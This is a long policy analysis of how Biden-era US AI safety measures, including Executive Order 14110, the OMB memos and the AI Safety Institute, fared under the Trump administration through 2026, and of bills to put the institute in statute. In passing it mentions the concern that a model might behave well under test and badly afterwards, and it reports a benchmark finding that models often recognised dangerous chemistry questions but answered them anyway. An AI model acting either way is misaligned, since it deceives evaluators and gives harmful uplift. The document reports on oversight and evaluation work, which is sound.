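Their results suggest that legal form isn't the whole explanation. In their Cox model, agencies that Congress created by statute had about a 65% lower risk of termination than those a president created by executive order. Agencies created by a department's own order had about a third less risk than those created by a president, although this estimate is imprecise. Officials can end agencies created by either kind of order without going to Congress, so legal difficulty can't explain the gap between them. Perhaps a new president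 is less interested in ending an office that a rival didn't create. If so, an AI safety office might last longer if a department head creates it than if the president does, even though neither gives it a statutory basis.

The evidence only partly supports the explanation that executive orders are weak because presidents use them when Congress refuses to act, and therefore for the least popular policies. Presidents and governors act alone less often under divided government, when another party controls at least part of the legislature, according to Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019). Bolton and Thrower (2016) studied the years from 1905 to 2013 and found that presidents used orders to get round a hostile Congress mainly before the mid-1940s, when Congress had less capacity to resist. In the first 100 days of his second term, Trump issued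 143 orders while Congress, which his own party controlled, enacted only five laws.

Presidents therefore have other reasons to use orders, such as speed and publicity. Selection remains a problem, however, because a bill needs a majority in both houses, while a president can issue an order alone, without anyone finding out how much support the policy has in Congress.

An executive order may also build support for its own policy. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model of interest groups and presidents to suggest that weak groups may need a sympathetic president to act alone first. The policy then strengthens its beneficiaries and softens the opposition. This is Patashnik's policy feedback, but it starts with an order instead of a law. If this is right, supporters of an AI safety office shouldn't always wait for a statute, because an existing office may win over some of the legislators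 whose votes a statute would need.

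## What happened to each part of the Biden executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110 gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 separate tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). When Trump revoked the order, less than 15 months after it was issued, officials had finished some of these tasks and barely started others. A few tasks were also based on laws that no president can revoke. A dataset that counted the order as a single revocation would not show these differences.

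### What Biden ordered

The reporting requirement was the part of the order that mattered most to AI developers. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company building, or planning to build, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, covering biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

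Until Commerce chose its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who owned a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report it. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

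Biden took the authority for this from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from companies to ensure industry can supply the country's defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised this use of a Cold War statute. The Commerce Department answered that the armed forces and their suppliers would soon depend on such models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable.

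Most of the order concerned the government itself. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, apply minimum safeguards to uses that affect people's rights or safety, and publish a list of its AI uses. Military and intelligence systems were exempt, and Biden asked his advisers to draft a separate memorandum on those systems.

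NIST had to write guidelines for red-team testing and a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which shares computing power and data with researchers. A task force would speed up the hiring of AI specialists. The White House science office had to write a framework to encourage makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from makers that followed the framework.

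### The revocation and the review

The revocation of 20 January 2025 did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out. So chief AI officers still had their jobs the next day, and OMB's guidance still applied.

Trump dealt with those actions three days later in Order 14179. Its text, which the trade-law site CustomsMobile reproduces, is narrower than the instruction Klare describes. The order required Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those items, and grant whatever exemptions they could while slower changes went through. OMB had 60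 days to revise its two memos on AI "as necessary".

An action therefore survived unless someone objected to it. "Dominance" is so loose a test that a reviewer could have used it to defend or condemn almost anything in the Biden programme, so the results reveal a good deal about what the new administration wanted.

| Part of the Biden programme | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 itself | Revoked | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
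| Company reporting duty | Lapsed | Commerce ran one survey and proposed a rule, but never finished the rule |
| OMB memo on using AI (M-24-10) | Rewritten | OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 |
| OMB memo on buying AI (M-24-18) | Rewritten | OMB replaced it with M-25-22 in April 2025 |
| Chief AI officers and their council | Kept | M-25-21 requires both |
| Public lists of AI uses | Kept | OMB collected them again in December 2025 |
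| NIST risk framework | Kept | The administration asked for edits in July 2025 |
| Research computing pilot | Kept | The administration backed it in July 2025 |
| DNA synthesis screening | Rewritten | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 |
| Hiring drive | Rewritten | M-25-21 encourages agencies to recruit AI specialists |
| 2024 national security memorandum | Kept, then revoked | Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026 |

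### The reporting rule that nobody finished

Commerce used the reporting duty once. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. The bureau decided to write a regulation requiring regular reports, but it didn't publish a proposal until 11 September. The comment period closed on 11 October, 101 days before Trump's inauguration.

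Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have told the bureau every quarter about any large training run or cluster planned for the next six months. The bureau would have replied with detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on it.

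The proposal is still the only document listed in FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*. Trump's officials had no regulation to repeal, so they could leave the proposal alone.

Congress granted the power behind the duty, so Trump's revocation didn't remove that power. The Defense Production Act allows a president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which is why Commerce could run its survey without a rule. A later president could order another survey the same way, as long as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force. It is hard to tell whether the first survey was useful. The Act treats the answers as confidential, so the public documents don't show what officials learned or what they did as a result.

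A finished rule might not have lasted either. On 15 January 2025 the same bureau issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI, which tightened export controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before dealing with public comments. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the formal notice had not yet been issued, but officials already had orders not to enforce the rule.

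### The budget office memos and the chief AI officers

OMB issued memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the last day of its 150-day deadline. The memo set the first binding safeguards for AI across the civilian government. Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Order 14179.

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has a different tone, directing agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and buy American AI. But it keeps much of the earlier structure. Every agency must still have a chief AI officer, and the largest must have a board of senior officials to oversee AI. OMB still chairs a council of the officers, although the council will now close after five years unless the OMB director extends it.

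Biden's OMB had applied its safeguards to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses of AI. Trump's OMB merged these into a single "high-impact" category, which includes using AI as a main basis for decisions that affect someone's legal rights. Before using AI in these ways, an agency must test the system and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor it, and stop using any system that can't meet the requirements. An agency can still waive a requirement, but it must now publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

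The new memo did drop some provisions of M-24-10. M-24-10 included extra practices on equity and algorithmic discrimination for AI that affects rights, according to the National Law Review. The new memo still requires agencies to consider civil rights in their assessments, but much less prominently. Brookings found that the new list of high-impact uses left out two earlier entries, on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent. The deadline for meeting the safeguards also moved from 1 December 2024 to April 2026.

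The second pair of memos, on buying AI, differed even less. Brookings found the continuity between them "more striking than the change". The main additions were a stronger preference for American products and a ban on companies using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

One reason for the continuity is that the law required OMB to issue a memo. The opening paragraph of M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cites two statutes as well as Biden's order as its basis. Trump's OMB acknowledged in a footnote that one of them, the AI in Government Act of 2020, required the new memo. The other, the Advancing American AI Act, requires agencies to list their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave most agencies until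 22 December 2025 to submit their next list, including systems they were still testing or had retired.

The chief AI officers had less legal protection. The new memo cites only two of Trump's executive orders as authority for the post, so OMB could probably have dropped it without breaking any law.

At least 57 agencies had a chief AI officer by July 2024, and the new memo kept the title. But the memo is a poor guide to what any particular agency does, because it, like Biden's, lets an agency give the title to an official who already has another job, such as the chief information officer. An agency could comply by appointing an officer with a staff and the authority to stop a risky project, or by adding a line to a busy manager's job description. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new guidance as similar to Biden's but more flexible and more dependent on each agency.

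### Standards, computing and biosecurity

The NIST framework predated Biden's order. Congress had asked for it in a January 2021 law, and NIST published it two years later, so the revocation did not affect its legal basis. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not to withdraw it. The research computing pilot also grew out of earlier work by a task force that Congress had created in the same law. The Action Plan proposed a "lean and sustainable" operation to connect more researchers to the pilot.

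More surprisingly, biosecurity remained on the new administration's agenda. In May 2025 Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework for screening DNA orders within 90 days. Biden's order had let DNA makers show that they followed the framework by simply attesting to it. Two months after Trump's order, the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement that didn't rely on voluntary attestation, though the plan itself didn't require anyone to screen orders.

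### The national security memorandum

Biden signed NSM-25, the memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, in October 2024. Trump left it in force when he revoked Order 14110, and it lasted more than 16 months into his term. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

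The White House justified the change in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, saying that NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. NSM-25 had stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The privacy group EPIC criticizes the new memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, saying that it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little idea of how to protect them.

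EPIC has a point about the lack of detail, but NSPM-11 does address safety. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must prioritise research on those properties. The NSA and the intelligence chiefs had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. Many AI safety researchers work on these same problems. The memorandum also addresses a different concern, that a company might switch off or alter a system that soldiers depend on. Agencies must prevent this through contract terms or other means and, as far as the law permits, must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

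Trump also asked for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems that would match M-25-21 as closely as appropriate. Because M-25-21 kept so much of M-24-10, the memorandum that abolished Biden's military policy could extend to the armed forces some safeguards that Biden's OMB wrote for civilian agencies. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does, because part of the new policy is in a classified annex. Even for NSM-25, the text doesn't show how far commanders followed it during the 16 months it remained in force.

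### Pre-release review returns as a voluntary scheme

Three days before he replaced NSM-25, Trump signed Order 14409, which gave the government a new way to examine frontier models early. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects the order to reports that such models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Trump had nearly signed a different version on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

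The version Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattack and the framework for voluntary review. The test would help the NSA decide which models count as covered frontier models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

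If a company decided in May to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in August, the proposed rule under Biden's order would have required it to notify Commerce by 15 July and then answer questions about its security and tests. Order 14409 does not require the company to report anything. If it chooses to take part, the government may get to use the finished model, which Biden's reporting duty did not guarantee.

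Trump's order is also narrower in subject, since it covers only hacking. A model that was dangerously good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking wouldn't be a covered frontier model, while Biden's reporting duty covered both risks. But Trump's order is arguably better aimed at hacking than Biden's was, because it tests what a model can do instead of measuring the computing used to train it. Capability is a better guide to danger, since developers may learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

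The White House contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advised companies in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

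### The Trump orders that Biden kept

Biden inherited two AI orders from Trump's first term and revoked neither. Order 13859, of February 2019, promoted American AI research and led to OMB guidance on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI. Order 13960, of December 2020, set out principles for trustworthy AI inside the government and required agencies to list their uses of AI.

Biden built on the 2020 order by making the new chief AI officers responsible for duties it had created and telling OMB to update or replace its instructions for the lists. Congress had already put the lists into statute in December 2022, so Biden was expanding a legal duty that had begun as his predecessor's instruction.

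This made it easier for Trump to keep parts of Biden's programme. His OMB could remove Order 14110 from the list of authorities behind its memo and cite Trump's 2020 order instead. A policy that officials can present as a continuation of the new president's own earlier work has an advantage that no study of revocations measures. Few AI safety measures will have this advantage, because it requires a president to return to office after a rival's term.

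### Did content or completion decide what lasted?

One explanation for these outcomes is that Trump's officials kept what suited their aims and dropped what didn't, whatever its legal form. Another is that finished work outlasted pending work, because officials can let a proposal lapse by ignoring it but have to act to eliminate a post that somebody already holds.

The reporting rule and the chief AI officers fit the second explanation well. So does Lowande and Poznansky's finding that presidents less often revoke orders whose effects are hard to reverse. But what the reporting rule tried to do helps explain why it was unfinished. OMB could complete its memo in 150 days because it was instructing other agencies, while Commerce was trying to bind some of the richest companies in the world and had to ask for comments first. The measures most likely to make enemies also tend to take the longest,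 so some would be both unfinished and unpopular when a new president arrived.

Cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions are more useful. The diffusion rule and the extra practices on discrimination were finished but unwelcome, and both were gone within four months. Biden's order on building AI infrastructure was unfinished but welcome. He signed it six days before leaving office, when agencies had hardly begun to carry it out, and Trump left it in force until July 2025, when he replaced it with his own order to speed up the construction of data centres. Biden's last cybersecurity order, also from January 2025, is still in force in an edited form. The Federal Register records changes as small as the removal of the word "novel", so somebody in the White House evidently read the order carefully and decided to keep most of it.

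The content of each part of the order therefore explains more about what happened to it than whether the work had been completed. This explanation may be partly circular, because the best evidence of what the administration wanted is often what it kept. Its wishes also changed. In January 2025 it saw no use for early information about frontier models, but by June 2026 it was asking companies for early access to them.

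The two statutes still required an OMB memo and lists of AI uses, so the 2025 review could not have ended without them. But OMB also kept the chief AI officers, which no statute required.

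## The US AI Safety Institute under two presidents

No statute required Trump's officials to keep the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department created it in November 2023 to help with the tasks in Biden's AI order, so Trump's revocation of that order removed its original purpose. But after fourteen months of work the institute had other reasons to exist, and the most valuable was a pair of agreements with AI companies.

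### Founding and the first company agreements

In the institute's strategy, published in May 2024, NIST gave two principles: the benefits of AI depend on its safety, and safety depends on science. The second was an admission that the institute would have to develop many of its tests before it could run them.

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and AI developers. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two sides would study how to measure and reduce a model's dangers, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The agreements were voluntary and did not require the companies to act on the suggestions.

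By the end of the year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested models before release and published the results. The Commerce and State Departments had also hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked in Biden's White House. She left in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's inauguration.

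The rest of the institute kept working. That same month, with Trump in office, it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The idea had come out of Scale's dealings with the institute in its earliest days, when Biden was president.

### The old and new mission statements

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

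The list of tasks below Lutnick's remarks was more practical. The table compares it with how NIST described the institute in 2024.

| Subject | 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Help industry test commercial AI, make use of it and secure it |
| Testing | Evaluate capabilities and safety risks across a range of areas | Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones |
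| Reducing risk | Study ways to reduce risks and suggest safety improvements to developers | Write guidelines for measuring and improving security |
| Dealings with companies | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Foreign systems | Not a stated task | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| Work abroad | Help to speed up safe innovation around the world | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |

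The institute's main aim and its work abroad changed most. Testing changed less, since Lutnick named cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, which were among the chief concerns of Biden's order. But a focus on "demonstrable" risks could exclude some of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers, such as a model that behaves well under test and badly afterwards. Lutnick did ask the institute to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

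Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because the institute was to uphold national security standards but not let them limit innovators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the news that the core mission would continue under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

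Later evidence supports both readings. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute: spreading AI through the economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The word "safety" isn't in the list. Yet in July the institute still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

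### The work that continued

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the first renaming. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how both governments' testers were helping the two companies find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The Trump administration also gave the institute new work, telling it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to collaborate with leading American developers. NIST later announced an agreement for the institute to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems that the government might buy.

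That last agreement could help the institute survive, because it may give another agency a stake in the institute's work, and Patashnik thinks such stakes help reforms last.

The institute's access to companies also grew. By mid-2026 it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. An administration that had rejected Biden's approach to AI had raised the number of developers with testing agreements from two to five.

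The Scale partnership took the longest to produce results. In October 2026, after twenty months and two name changes, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This work is close to what the founders had in mind, and it survived the change of party with little visible interruption.

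### Two directors in three months

Most of the institute's visible troubles began in April 2026, fifteen months after the inauguration. The Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was out within days.

There are two accounts of why Burns left. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

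Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department chose someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to a note on the article, it originally said that Burns would leave the institute.

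The two accounts disagree on whether Burns had started the job and on who made the decision. The department gave no motive, so the accounts are easier to reconcile on that point. It may have changed direction because the White House objected to Anthropic. If so, the objection was to one company and not to the AI industry, since Christiano wasn't removed over his past at OpenAI. The objection was also selective, because the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company had given it to only about 40 organisations.

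Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST only on 30 June, has filled in since.

Counting Kelly, the institute lost three directors in about seventeen months. Only her departure came close to the change of president.

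### The publishing pause

In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Taking down the page didn't in itself end the agreements, and two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that its testing and research were continuing. But the removal made it harder for outsiders to know which companies had agreed to what.

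A more serious loss followed in June. The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new order on frontier models, Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some people in the administration thought the order required a new group to do work the institute was already doing.

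Officials had become more worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and an attacker might use a detailed account of what a model can do to decide which one to use. That would justify withholding some findings, but hardly all of them.

The pause had exceptions. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the institute's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The institute found that the model might be harder to manipulate than similar Chinese models, but warned that users who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. The same month the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on another Chinese model.

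Both exceptions concerned foreign systems. Before the pause, the institute had also published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Budd, a Republican, praised those evaluations in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) and asked the White House to let such publication continue. The American public can therefore still learn something about what the government thinks of Chinese models, but much less about the American models that most people use, though the institute published results on those too in 2024.

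The institute also still publishes advice on how to test models. Its draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, now open for comment, covers how to measure the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, a central problem in judging whether AI makes it easier to build a weapon. NIST's list of AI news, as of 5 December 2026, includes that draft but no model assessment later than the one of Kimi K3. The list is incomplete, though, because it omits the assessment of GLM-5.2.

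### On the edge of the biggest decisions

In June 2026 the government intervened more forcefully against an AI company than it ever had under Biden. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to cut off foreign access, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, and the models went offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

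The institute had been set up to help judge whether particular frontier models were too dangerous to release, but Transformer reported that it had only a peripheral part in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed much of the trouble to personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration, although a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

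Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the publication's main funder also employs people who argue for stronger AI policy. But the account fits with Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which reported that Fall attended technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to the models at a G7 summit with Trump.

The institute may have had more say in how the dispute ended. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the tests may have helped officials to back down. But the public learned of the researchers' opinion only through Anthropic, and because of the publishing pause nobody outside could check it against a report. Transformer credited pressure from Bessent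 and Wiles with reopening access.

The institute arguably lost influence because its subject had become more important. In 2024 few senior officials had strong opinions about how to test a frontier model. Once such models looked able to threaten banks and power grids, the treasury secretary and the cyber director both wanted to be in charge. The institute was a small technical office that no law required anyone to consult, and its director had been in the job for less than two months.

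### Turnover among the White House's AI advisers

The people the institute had to persuade were also changing. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, left that post in March 2026. He was a special government employee, a category limited to 130 days of service, according to Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). He was able to stay into the second year of the term because he hadn't served the days consecutively. His colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Thomas Lind, who led policy for Cairncross, was also preparing to leave, which Axios noted would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

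An official could leave a post and keep influence. Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, and in June Transformer still counted him among the people Trump listened to. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council kept arguing for much the same policies from inside the White House. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow.

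In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. He also announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton and three other officials lead the force. Like the institute, it has no basis in statute (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

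Lutnick was the main exception to this turnover. He renamed the institute in 2025 and still headed its parent department in October 2026. His support probably did a good deal to keep the institute open, but it didn't give the institute strong influence over decisions he had to share with half a dozen rivals.

### A second new name and a move towards the White House

The second renaming followed from Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence" and had nothing to do with the institute's work. He had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025, as Justin Hendrix recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026).

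Its mission statement hardly changed. NIST kept the list of tasks from June 2025, changing only "AI" to "SI" and two references to its Information Technology Laboratory to "NIST staff". The first renaming, by contrast, had come with a new purpose.

The reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House could have a larger effect. Months earlier, around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the institute jointly, according to Reuters. So Cairncross, the cyber director, was already one of the institute's managers when he helped order the publishing pause. A White House official defended the October plan, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the institute's leaders closer to where officials were making decisions about AI.

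The events of June support that argument. The institute sat inside NIST, some distance from the president, and its tests seem to have had little influence when Lutnick and Bessent decided what to do about Anthropic. That distance protected the institute's technical judgement, but the judgement was of little use if nobody consulted it. Officials who work near Kratsios and Cairncross would at least have a chance to explain a finding before a decision.

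But the publishing pause supports the critics. Federal crash-testers share their results with the public, as ABC News pointed out, so a carmaker can't easily persuade an official to suppress them. If the institute's results go only to the White House, its staff don't have that protection. They could report that a favoured company's model is dangerous and see nobody act on it. They might also learn which findings are unwelcome and stop looking for them.

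There is no evidence so far that closeness to the White House has brought the institute more money. That closeness might also make the institute more vulnerable in 2029, when a new president will replace most of the White House staff. If the institute's most experienced people and best contacts are in the White House, the institute could lose them in the transition even if the office inside NIST survives.

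### The budget

Reports of the institute's budget differ because some include a loan. The usual figure of $10 million a year covers only its appropriation. In 2026 it also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. Transformer spread the loan over two years and arrived at about $15 million for 2026. This also explains why one report puts the budget of the institute's British counterpart at eight times the institute's and another puts it at almost six times.

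*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the software vendor Granted AI, reports that the institute's appropriation was the same in 2024 and 2025. A vendor's blog isn't the strongest source, but if the figure is right, Trump's officials neither cut nor increased the institute's regular funding. Meanwhile, the number of companies with testing agreements more than doubled. The loan helps for a while, but it doesn't entitle the institute to money in later budgets.

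### Six parts at four dates

The grades below are rough judgements of how well each part of the foothold equipped the institute for its original work.

| Part | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Weak: Biden's order | Weak: a decision by the Commerce Department | Weak: no change | Weak: no change |
| Mandate and name | Strong: AI safety in general | Fair: mainly security risks | Fair: no change | Fair: new name, same tasks |
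| Money | Fair: about $10 million | Fair: about $10 million | Fair: about $15 million with the loan | Fair: about $10 million, plus any of the loan that remains |
| Staff | Strong: a director and a specialist team | Fair: the first director gone | Fair: good specialists, unstable leadership | Weak: an acting head, and three senior officials due to move |
| Access to companies | Fair: two developers | Fair: two developers | Strong: five developers | Strong: no sign that any agreement has ended |
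| Influence | Fair: advice to developers and published tests | Fair: new tasks from the president | Weak: a small role in the main decisions | Uncertain: closer to the White House, less visible to the public |

The staff grades are the most open to dispute. In July 2026, Transformer described the institute's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and someone who cares only about the quality of its tests might rate its staff as strong throughout. The December grade is low because a small office can't easily spare three senior people while it has no director of its own.

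Between late 2024 and mid-2025, when the presidency changed parties, the institute lost its first director and part of its mandate. A study conducted six months after the inauguration would still have found the transition fairly successful. Over the following year, the institute's access to companies improved, but it went through two more directors, stopped publishing most of its model reviews and had little say in the most important decisions.

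Much of this later damage came from internal turnover and from rivalry among officials who all served the same president. The publishing pause, however, was a deliberate policy, prompted by models that hadn't existed in January 2025. The change of party may also have contributed to some of the later trouble. If Kelly or a settled successor had still been in charge in April 2026, the White House and the Commerce Department would have had no vacancy to mishandle.

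The institute's weak legal basis mattered even though Trump's officials never used it to shut the institute. No law set out how to choose a director, what the institute had to publish or who had to hear its findings, so they could change all three without asking Congress. OpenAI, one of the country's largest AI companies, called for a stronger institute a week before the publishing pause became known, but its support didn't keep the institute's reports public.

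## The bills to give the US institute a basis in law

A commerce secretary could close the institute without asking Congress. Establishing the institute by statute would take away that power and write into law whatever duties Congress gave it.

Much else would stay the same. The president would still choose the commerce secretary, who would choose the institute's director under both House texts Congress has considered. Appropriators would still set the budget each year, and Congress has emptied statutory offices before by giving them no money. It can also fund an office that has no statute, as Roll Call reports it did for the institute in fiscal 2026.

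### Three designs for the same office

The oldest of the bills is the Future of AI Innovation Act. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced it on 26 February 2026 after a 2024 version failed to become law. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the sponsors updated the bill to reflect Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute under Lutnick.

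The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) gives the institute the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The bill lists 17 functions, some only distantly related to frontier models, such as keeping a list of occupations that need more training.

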